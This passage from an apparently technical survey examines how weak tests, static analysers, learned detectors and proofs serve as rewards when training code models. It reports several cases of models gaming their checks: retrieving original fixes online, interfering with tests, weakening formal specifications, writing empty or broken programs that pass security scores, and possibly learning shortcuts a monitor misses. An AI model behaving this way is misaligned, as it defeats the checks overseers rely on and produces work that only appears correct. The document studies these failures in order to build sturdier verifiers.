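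Another of their experiments suggests that chance could account for a difference of a point or two. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own earlier programs, using about 5,000 that were correct, 5,000 that were incorrect, or 5,000 chosen at random. Its single-attempt score fell to 36.0% with the correct programs, 34.0% with the incorrect ones and 32.8% with the random ones. The random set gave a score 1.2 points lower than the incorrect set, even though it included some correct programs.

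### Repaired tests for TACO and KodCode

In *Themis*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ye, Liu and colleagues automatically repaired existing training sets. For each problem, a language model wrote one program to generate test inputs and another to reject invalid ones, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. To save training time, they kept about 20 tests per problem, chosen mainly because they exposed wrong solutions. In the original TACO collection, 39.7% of problems had five tests or fewer.

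Four models with 7 billion parameters were trained on TACO problems with either the original or the new tests. The table gives each model's average score on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

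The paper gives an average of 56.7 for the first model with the new tests, but that model's three scores average 53.9. Models scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on average with the new tests, and every model scored higher on all three benchmarks. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, because Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins. The two training sets may have contained slightly different problems, because the repair failed for some problems.

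The same team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a collection of synthetic programming problems. After training on 10,000 random problems, the model's average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Nearly every program soon earned full reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the policy hardly changed. Ye and colleagues blame false positives, but overly easy problems would have had the same effect. When they removed problems that were easy or had too few tests, the score rose to 57.7. New tests for this filtered set raised it to 58.8, so the new tests account for about 1.1 points of the gain.

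### What could explain the difference?

The results are closer than they first appear, because Zhang's upper bound of 0.75 points is just below the smallest average gain that Ye and colleagues found. Ye, He and their colleagues were also testing their own tools, without a preregistered analysis. Still, better tests might really matter more for competition problems, for several reasons.

TACO's tests passed wrong programs much more often than MBPP's did. He and colleagues checked programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and found that 39% of those that passed TACO's tests were wrong, rising to 82% on the hardest problems. In Zhang's experiment with MBPP, only about 15% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, and about 7% were actually wrong. The comparison is rough because the error rate depends on which model wrote the programs. For example, 12% of GPT-4o's programs that passed TACO's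 tests were wrong.

The type of error differed too. Competition problems usually require a fast algorithm, but a slow one can also pass small tests. Of the wrong programs by language models that He and colleagues examined, 30% failed because they were too slow. If the obvious slow method earns full reward, training does little to push the policy toward a better one.

Difficulty also seems to matter within the competition studies. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) found that training with better tests instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on easy problems, which the model could mostly solve already, but led to more sustained progress on medium and hard ones. In Ye and colleagues' TACO results, the new tests added an average of 2.3 points on medium LiveCodeBench problems, 0.6 on hard ones and nothing on easy ones. But their models also improved by 1.1 to 2.4 points on MBPP+, whose problems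 are as simple as Zhang's. Better tests for hard training problems may therefore help with easy problems too.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) made a similar comparison with longer software engineering tasks. It trained a model on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original tests or strengthened ones. With the strengthened tests, the model mastered fewer tasks during training but did better on other tasks afterwards. Weak tests inflated the training reward, as in Zhang's experiment, but here they also left the model somewhat less skilled.

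Model size is a possible explanation, but none of these studies isolates it. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests helped a model with 32 billion parameters, but it also used competition problems. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports gains at the same size, but its method also replaced the pass/fail reward with a more finely graded one, so the gains may not come entirely from the tests.

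HardTests reduced false negatives as well as false positives. TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and HardTests rejected 8%. In one problem, the answer is the result of a division and can be off by a small amount. TACO compares the printed text exactly, whereas HardTests compares the numbers, so TACO rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places. Some of the gain from HardTests may therefore come from rewarding correct programs that TACO had rejected. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, the stronger MBPP+ tests rejected some acceptable programs that the original tests had rewarded.

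## How far can stronger tests and proofs close the gap?

A new test improves a verifier only if correct programs pass it, and the defects in MBPP+ show that such tests are hard to write. Besides adding tests, developers can look for a verifier's bugs before training, change what the policy learns from a pass, monitor how the policy works, or replace the tests with proofs.

### What a bad test does

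Of the eight order-lookup functions in Case A, two are correct, two crash on a customer without orders, and four return wrong dates. Suppose the function should return Python's "no value" marker, `None`, for such a customer, and a developer asks a language model for a test that exposes the crash. The model's test correctly uses a customer without orders but wrongly expects an empty string.

The test now rejects the two crashing versions, but it also rejects the two correct ones. All eight rollouts earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. The false positive rate falls from 33% to 0%, but the false negative rate rises from 0% to 100%, so J falls from 0.67 to 0. The result would be worse if one of the crashing versions returned an empty text instead. Only that version would pass, and it would get an advantage of about +2.65, while each correct version would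 get about −0.38.

### Running each new test on the reference solution

Rajan ran into this problem when trying to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks with weak tests. For each wrong patch that had passed, a language model wrote a test meant to reject it. A model judge then read the test and decided, by a majority of three votes, whether it would work. After three rounds, the judge classified 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

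Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved. Only one passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. Six failed on the reference fix, and the test software could not run the remaining one. One of the six expected Django's `escape` function, which converts special characters into HTML codes, to do the reverse.

Rajan therefore added a step that runs each new test on the reference fix before the test reaches the judge. If the test fails, the loop discards it and requests another. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The table compares the versions of the loop.

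| Version | Tasks considered repaired | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 of 11 | $5.57 |
| Reference check, failed tests not replaced | 3 of 11 (estimate) | not reported |
| Reference check, failed tests replaced | 9 of 11 | $3.60 |
| The same, with one vote instead of three | 8 of 11 | $2.13 |

Most of the recovery from three tasks to nine came from trying again. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt asking for tests of different properties.

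The repair takes few resources, but nine out of 11 may overstate its success. After the reference check, the loop still relied on the judge's prediction that a test would reject the wrong patch instead of running the test on that patch. The check also doesn't show that a test accepts correct fixes other than the reference. A test that requires the function name `get_annotation`, like the one OpenAI found, would pass the check because the reference fix uses that name. Rajan did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so the effect on learning is unknown.

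### Training a model to write tests

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built the reference check into a reward. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in turn, one to write tests and one to write programs, on 15,249 problems from TACO. The test writer's reward has two parts:

- **Discrimination** is the share of the other model's programs that fail at least one valid test. A test is valid if the reference solution passes it.
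- **Validity** is the number of valid tests divided by the total number of tests, or by a fixed minimum if the total is smaller.

If a set of tests contains three valid ones and four of six programs fail at least one of them, the discrimination reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. (The paper's printed formula would count programs that pass at least one valid test, but the paper's explanation and worked example match the definition above.) The minimum in the second part prevents a writer from earning full validity with one trivial test. With a minimum of ten, that test would earn only 0.1.

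The programming model's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. As the programming model's mistakes become subtler, the test writer has to find harder cases to earn its own reward.

Lee and colleagues evaluated the tests by using them to choose the best of several programs for each problem. The trained model's tests improved accuracy 3.1 times as much as the untrained model's did, and they were better than GPT-4.1's tests. The programming model ended up about as good as one trained on TACO's own tests. That is useful where nobody has written tests, but TACO's tests are weak, so matching them is a modest result. The method also needs a reference solution for every problem. Where a task has several acceptable answers, the test writer can earn reward by rejecting correct programs whose answers differ from the reference solution's.

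Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters. It sees a program and writes tests for it. During training, the program is taken to be correct, so a test that crashes or expects a different output earns a penalty. A test that passes earns a reward based on its branch coverage:

reward = (e^(α × coverage) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

The constant α determines how much the last few branches count. If α is 3, covering half the branches earns 0.18 and covering 90% earns 0.73, so the last tenth is worth 0.27. With a reward equal to the coverage, it would be worth only 0.1. The researchers chose this shape because a model rewarded in proportion to coverage neglected unusual cases. They also give larger rewards for tests of more complex programs.

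On MBPP+ problems, 84% of the trained model's tests passed on correct code, compared with 40% before training and 66% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o-mini wrote several programs for a problem, picking the one that passed the most of these tests raised accuracy on MBPP+ from 71.3% to 76.9%. Tests from CodeRM, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, raised it to 75.2%.

However, a test can earn the reward without failing on any wrong program, and branch coverage cannot reveal missing code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can filter out incorrect code but are weak evidence that code is correct. Choosing among finished programs also demands less of the tests than rewarding a model in training, because those programs were not selected for passing these particular tests.

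### Attacking the verifier before training

Programmers often search for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated, awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies this to verifiers, with model answers as the inputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define some tasks with known answers.
2. Generate answers that are right or wrong by design, for example one that mentions the right number but then gives a different final answer.
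3. Grade every answer with the verifier and with a stricter version of it.
4. Record both verdicts.
5. Inspect the answers that the original verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects, then add checks that would catch them.

Ray tried this on verifiers for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Verifiers with deliberate bugs accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates do not estimate how faulty real verifiers are, because Ray wrote both the bugs and the answers that trigger them.

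It is more informative to see which repairs mattered. For tool calls, Ray added one check at a time:

| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| + the tool's name is right | 374 |
| + the values are right | 187 |
| + there are no extra fields | 124 |
| + no field appears twice | 62 |
| + there is no text around the call | 0 |

For programs, the most useful repairs were to stop accepting printed text as proof of a correct result and to add hidden tests.

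Ray also tested how easily a simple learner would find the bugs. The learner chose among a fixed set of answer templates and became more likely to choose those that were rewarded. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, 97% of its answers earned a reward at the end, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of them. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, both figures were 91%. In a separate test, a search guided only by rewards took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the faulty arithmetic verifier accepted in 94 out of 100 trials.

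The procedure also works on verifiers already in use. Math-Verify, one of the libraries Xin tested, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task required the marker. A stricter checker rejected all 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so in this test the extra strictness rejected no correct work. Ray still presents the choice as a trade-off, because the stricter checker could read only 76% of the answers, while Math-Verify could read 90%.

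Fuzzing runs on an ordinary computer before any expensive training. But it finds only the kinds of bug that somebody thought to generate, and the strict verifier may have faults of its own. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unclear how much fuzzing would help training.

### Learning mainly from failures

Failing a valid test is stronger evidence than passing one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this difference, which lowers the probability of rollouts that fail and gives no direct reinforcement to those that pass.

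They first measured how often programs that pass a programming competition's public tests are still wrong. Competitors can see these few tests, but a solution counts as correct only if it passes the hidden tests. Among programs by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO.

For a group of G rollouts, of which c pass, the method minimises this loss:

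loss = (c/G) × (1/G) × sum over failed rollouts of (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives a failed rollout, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, and β is a constant. As π falls, the last factor shrinks, and so does the pressure to lower π further. If β is 1 and π is a tenth of π_ref, the pressure is about 18% of what it is when the two are equal. This stops training from pushing the policy ever further away from its old mistakes.

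Passing rollouts affect only the weight c/G. If none passes, the weight is 0 and the group is ignored, because failures alone do not show what the policy should do instead. In Case A, four of eight rollouts pass, including the two crashing versions, so the weight is 0.5. GRPO would give each crashing version an advantage of +1, while the negative-only method only suppresses the four versions that return wrong dates. Some of the probability those four lose will still go to the crashing versions, because the method can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

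The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's attempts is correct.

| Benchmark and number of attempts | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests, 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests, 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

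With one attempt, GRPO is clearly better, even though some of the programs it reinforced were wrong. The negative-only method hardly improves on the untrained model on CodeContests and is slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. With many attempts, the negative-only method does better than GRPO. GRPO concentrates probability on solutions that have already passed, whereas the negative-only method keeps the policy's answers more varied. This variety also carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests, the negative-only model solved an average of 29.5% of the problems on three other programming benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for the GRPO model and 23.7% for the untrained model.

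A developer who wants one good program is therefore better off with GRPO. A correct program among 512 is useful only if the developer can identify it, which takes a better check than the public tests. The main comparison includes no run with a perfect verifier, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from avoiding false positives and how much from keeping answers varied.

Xu and colleagues' method also assumes that every program that fails a public test is wrong, which makes sense for well-checked competition problems. But SWE-Gym's tests often reject reasonable fixes, so training only on failures there would suppress correct fixes without reinforcing any of them.

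### Filtering tasks and monitoring behaviour

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team combined several checks to train coding models. One check removes unsuitable tasks before training. An AI agent explores each task's files, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. Some instructions, for example, referred to private discussions the model could not read.

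The agent was good at recognising clear instructions but less reliable at judging whether the tests matched them. On human-labelled tasks, its precision on this second question never exceeded 79%, so at least a fifth of its positive verdicts were wrong. Showing it the reference fix raised its recall to 87%. The check also takes a fair amount of computation. Each verdict took 24 to 37 steps on average, and the final decision combined three or five verdicts. A model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

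The filter also showed that tasks the model never solved were faulty more often than tasks it usually solved. Developers who keep only the hardest tasks may therefore keep many with bad tests.

A second check monitors how the model arrives at its patch. SWE-bench tasks come from real projects, so a model can sometimes find the original fix online instead of working it out. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and switched off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Even so, the model retrieved a solution in 4.3% of training runs, and 72% of those runs passed the tests, compared with 60% of all runs. When the model tried to interfere with the tests, only 47% of runs passed.

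The monitor records each run's commands, network access and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A run that matches a pattern receives a penalty during training. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer examines new runs for shortcuts not yet on the list and adds those that recur. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

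| Share of all runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was nearly eight points lower with the monitor. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts.

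The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor used to train the model was also used to decide which passes counted as clean. The model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have learned some that the monitor does not detect. A separate reviewer with a list of patterns not used in training could distinguish the two. The monitor also does not address weak tests. A copied fix is usually correct, so the tests should accept it, and the objection is to how the model obtained it. A wrong patch that passes the tests still earns full reward if the model wrote it without a shortcut.

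### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so verifiers have to improve with them. For example, without the monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes dropped sharply. When the team trained models to build web pages, a judge that looked at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page avoided this problem.

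Other studies also found that more incorrect code passed the same tests when a stronger model wrote it, as with GPT-4 on HumanEval and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

However, the evidence doesn't show that this claim always holds. *The Verification Horizon* compares training with and without a monitor, but a direct test would compare an updated monitor with a fixed one. It also calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained training, whereas six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* never learned to exploit an easy flaw in a check. Longer training might have changed that. Some fixed verifiers also don't weaken as models improve. If a function takes a single 32-bit integer, testing every input is as reliable for a strong model as for a weak one, provided the model can't interfere with the test or its expected answers.

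The claim is most convincing for work that no available check covers completely, such as changes to large software projects. Even there, revising a verifier does not always improve it. The Qwen Team used an AI agent to score finished projects from long programming tasks and rewrote the agent's instructions several times. The agent's accuracy at picking the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added even more detailed rules.

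### How a proof covers every input

A program verifier can check all inputs without running the program on any of them. This function finds a customer's latest order:

```
def latest(dates):
    best = None
    for d in dates:
        # best is the latest date so far, or None if there was none
        if best is None or d > best:
            best = d
    return best
```

The comment states a loop invariant, a fact that holds every time the program reaches that point. To prove the function correct, the verifier checks that the invariant is true at the start, when the function has seen no dates, that if it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true before the next, and that once the dates run out, it implies that the function returns the latest one. The proof covers any number of dates, from a customer with no orders to one with a million.

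A programmer writes the specification, the code and hints such as invariants in a formal notation. A verifier turns them into many small logical claims, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. A correct program can still fail verification if the hints are too weak for the solver to complete the proof.

### Training on proofs

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a verifier as a training reward. The model receives a specification and writes both the program and the hints. It can consult the verifier over up to 20 turns and revise its work after each report.

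A plain pass/fail reward has two weaknesses here. At first, most attempts at a hard proof fail, so a whole group often earns 0 and every advantage is 0. The model can also cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume something it should prove. The researchers therefore score each attempt as follows:

score = share of obligations proved − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the program assumes what it should prove + 2 if the whole proof is valid

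The share is a weighted average over several types of obligation. In code-writing tasks, requirements on the final result count twice as much as safety requirements such as staying within the bounds of a list. If a program meets one of two result requirements and all its safety requirements, and has no other obligations, its share is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. The specification fixes the number of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its share by adding easy ones.

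A legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a legitimate complete proof scores between 2 and 3. A program that passes because the model changed the specification scores at most 0. A program that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

The researchers also trained a separate model to write only the hints, then froze it and used it to complete the main model's proofs. Each attempt receives the higher of its two scores, one with this help and one without.

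Models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters were trained on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the Dafny language, which has a built-in verifier. The table gives the share of new problems that the largest model solved with a complete, valid proof.

| Training | Writing hints for existing code | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
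| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward made little difference when the model wrote only hints, but a large difference when it also wrote the code. Without the separate hint-writing model, the result for code and proof was 88.7%, so most of the gain came from elsewhere. Smaller models also improved, but none exceeded 54% on that task. The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported results for the version of each model that did best on the test problems, though they chose the pass/fail model's version the same way.

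The skill also transferred to a language and verifier that the model had not been trained on. On problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the model's success rate at writing both code and proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### From a proof to a working patch

A second collection, SWE-Proof, is based on SWE-bench Verified. For each reported problem, it formally specifies what a small Python program must do to capture the required behaviour. After training, the largest model's success rate at writing and proving these programs rose from 56.3% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7, tested under the same conditions without this training, reached 97.3%.

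These proofs cover only the small program, not the software project. In another experiment, the model had to submit a real patch along with the proven program. The share of patches that passed the project's tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the two skills improve together. But the model was also rewarded for patches that passed tests of the same kind, and the experiment did not include a model trained on those tests alone, so the proofs may not have caused the gain. Without the hint-writing model, the rate went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear upward trend over training. The patches themselves remain unproven and could contain the faults that project tests miss.

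The method also needs a formal specification for every task. The median specification was 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 lines in SWE-Proof. The checks against cheating prevent the model from changing a specification, but they can't correct one that was already wrong, like the faulty Lean statements described earlier. Even with a correct specification, a program that takes a year to find the latest order would pass unless the specification limited its running time.

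## What happens when a security check is added to the reward?

A formal specification can require a program to withstand an attack, but few programming tasks come with such a specification. Developers who want a model to write secure code usually keep the functional tests and add a second score for security. This can help a great deal, but the security check is also incomplete, and the model can learn to pass it without removing the vulnerability.

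### Three ways to look for vulnerabilities

A static analyser can examine branches that no test reaches, but it finds only the flaws its rules describe. Sometimes a small rewrite of the code removes the warning without fixing the vulnerability.

A learned detector is a language model trained to recognise vulnerable code. It needs no hand-written rules and can classify fragments that do not compile, but its predictions are based on the code's text, so they may be wrong about what the code would do when run.

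Although a successful attack in a security test is strong evidence of a vulnerability, a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks with tests for both function and security. The paper's own system, FALCON, runs the code and applies fixed rules to a record of the run. The last column gives Youden's index J, which here is the first percentage minus the second.

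| Check | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 34% | 18% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| FALCON's rules applied to the record of a run | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

The comparison favours FALCON because the benchmark supplied the attacks and the rules only had to detect when one succeeded, which is easier than finding an attack. When GPT-5.4 attacked programs it had written, one attempt per task exposed a violation in 20% of tasks, and 10 to 20 attempts raised that to 40%. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved only from 14% to 17% with more attempts.

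### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Suppose a program gets one point for passing the unit tests and another if the security check finds nothing wrong. An empty function gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so it gets the security point.

| Program | Function | Security | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works but is insecure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
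| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Broken and insecure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is an equal average of the test and security scores, a program that does nothing gets the same reward as one that works but is insecure. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains three of each, plus two that are broken and insecure. GRPO gives the first two kinds an advantage of about +0.58 and the broken, insecure programs about −1.73, so training reinforces doing nothing as strongly as writing working but insecure code.

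The product removes that incentive, but all eight rollouts now earn 0, so the policy learns nothing from the task. The average at least separates the broken, insecure programs from the rest. It also gives its highest reward to programs that are both working and secure, so the danger is greatest on tasks where the policy rarely writes them.

A defence can also break a program by being too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a function stores values in the header of a web response. An attacker could put a line break in a value to insert extra headers. One model's code blocked line breaks but also rejected valid lists of languages, so it passed the security test and failed the functional one. The paper's own system keeps a revised program only if one test result improves and the other does not get worse.

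### ReaL: unit tests and a static analyser

The static analyser of Yao and colleagues, which follows user input to database commands, is part of a training method called ReaL. Its reward is

reward = α × security + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

The security score is 1 if the analyser finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues say they average the two scores, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Code that does not run earns −1. Yao and colleagues added the unit tests because, in early experiments with the analyser alone, the policy learned to write empty programs or only comments.

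The models had 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO. The table shows how the largest model did on new tasks from two collections: SecCodePLT+, which covers many kinds of weakness, and SafeSQL, which covers only database commands. "Secure" means the analyser found no weaknesses.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
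| Before training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Unit tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Analyser only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Both (ReaL) | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on unit tests alone made the database code far less secure. The share of secure programs fell from 88% to 6% in the largest model, and from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8% in the two smaller ones. The damage depends on the tasks, however. On SecCodePLT+, the largest model's share of secure programs fell by only four points, and the share that were both working and secure rose because many more programs worked.

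With the combined reward, programs worked almost as well as with unit tests alone and were about as secure as with the analyser alone. But the analyser that supplied the reward also graded the results, so the results left out any vulnerability it had missed in training. Yao and colleagues also trained a model with security tests in place of the analyser's score. Only 32% of that model's SecCodePLT+ programs counted as working and secure, compared with 62% with ReaL, but this comparison has the same problem because the analyser graded both models.

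A security score is also useless if it never varies, because it cannot favour one program over another. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model on competition problems, basing 40% of the reward on Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and the rest on progress towards passing the tests. In a pilot evaluation with 20 problems, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program from any version of the model, so every program got the same security score, including those that passed no tests.

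### SecCoderX: a learned detector

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn known vulnerabilities into 24,000 programming tasks likely to provoke the same mistakes. Unit tests for so many tasks would have required a lot of resources, so their method, SecCoderX, never runs the code during training. It checks for vulnerabilities with a learned detector and compares each program with the answer the model gave before training to judge whether it still performs the task.

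The detector has 8 billion parameters and receives both the code and the type of weakness to look for. The researchers rejected static analysers as too slow, too limited in coverage and often unable to process code that does not compile. On four sets of labelled code, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable examples on average, but only 59% of the examples it flagged were vulnerable. If half the examples were vulnerable, it also flagged about 56% of the safe ones, which gives a J of about 0.26.

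The reward combines four scores:

reward = format + v + l + v × l × (1 + s)

- The format score is 1 if the answer is in a marked code block.
- The security score v is 2 if the detector considers the code safe and 0 otherwise.
- The length score l is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- The similarity s, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the program's structure matches the original, ignoring the names of variables.

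Suppose the original answer is an insecure program of 20 lines, the detector makes no mistakes and every answer has the right format:

| New program | v | l | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, 24 lines | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Harmless but broken, 20 lines | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |

The length score lowers the reward for empty code. But a harmless program of the right length still earns far more than a working insecure one, and almost as much as a proper fix, because the reward doesn't test whether the program works.

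The results were modest. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CWEval, the number of secure programs rose from 40 to 46 out of 119, while the average share of functional tests passed fell from 60% to 56%. A combined measure, which credits each secure program with the share of functional tests it passes, rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. On a second benchmark, CyberSecEval, the combined measure rose from 32.0% to 37.3%, but a language model judged whether that code worked. For CodeLlama-7B, an older model, the combined measure on CWEval fell by about one point.

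Two earlier training methods did much worse, lowering the Qwen model's average on the combined measure from 32% to about 20%, mainly because fewer programs worked. With SecCoderX, the model's pass rate on HumanEval+, which tests general programming, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

Wu and colleagues then removed the scores one at a time. Removing the length score lowered security by 5.7 points and the combined measure by 2.3. Removing the similarity score lowered function by 5.6 points but raised security by 2.0 and the combined measure by 0.5. These results therefore support the length score more than the similarity score, which protects function but somewhat lowers security.

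A vulnerability may also depend on only a few tokens, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second model marks the tokens that make the code safe, and the method adds a bonus for each one. If the program contains a vulnerability, the method divides a penalty equally among all its tokens. With this training, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Python programs on CWEval that both worked and were secure rose from 45.0% to 54.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary PPO. Some of the gain came from preliminary imitation training, which reached 47.8% by itself.

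### FALCON: attacks on the running code

FALCON bases its security score on counterexamples, which are inputs that make the program do something forbidden. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the program with hostile inputs. The scripts do not state what the right result would be.
2. Automatic checks discard probes that fake a successful attack, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to test or by reading a secret file themselves.
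3. FALCON runs the remaining probes in an isolated environment and records what the program does.
4. Fixed rules look for crashes and for 21 kinds of evidence, such as the contents of a forbidden file in the program's output.

Leaving out the expected result avoids one source of error in tests written by models. FALCON can use a language model to judge the record when the rules are inconclusive, but Le and colleagues left this step out of training to avoid penalising secure code by mistake, which could teach the policy to write overly defensive programs.

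The reward is again an equal average:

reward = 0.5 × share of unit tests passed + 0.5 × security

The security score is 0 if the rules confirm an attack and 1 otherwise, even if no probe produced usable evidence. A function that does nothing can therefore earn 0.5. To save time, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote one fixed set of probes per task before training, based on the untrained policy's solutions.

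### When the reward rises but security does not

A partly correct security check can make systematic errors that a policy may learn to exploit. To test this, Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on SecCodePLT+, using GRPO and six security scores. They ran each setting three times. They graded the trained models on 164 new tasks with SecCodePLT+'s own unit and security tests, which the reward did not use. SecCodePRM is a learned model that scores the security of code.

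| Security score in the reward | Working and secure, 3B | Working and secure, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL's analyser + SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON + ReaL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The training reward rose in every setting. But when the smaller model's only security score came from ReaL's analyser or SecCodePRM, the share of programs that both worked and were secure eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

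The results also suggest that ReaL's original figures were too high for the smaller model. Yao and colleagues' analyser rated 60% of its programs as working and secure, but the figure was 39% with the security tests used in this experiment. For the larger model, the figures were much closer, at 62% and 57%. The two experiments used different training algorithms, so the grading may not explain the whole difference.

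Le and colleagues found a similar gap without training a model. GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs for CWEval and revised them over five rounds, guided by one of four checks. When a language model judged the code by reading it, the share of programs it considered secure rose by 16.0 percentage points, but the share that passed CWEval's functional and security tests did not change. When a model wrote security tests with expected outputs, the share of programs passing those tests rose by 11.8 points, but the share passing CWEval's tests fell by 1.7 points.

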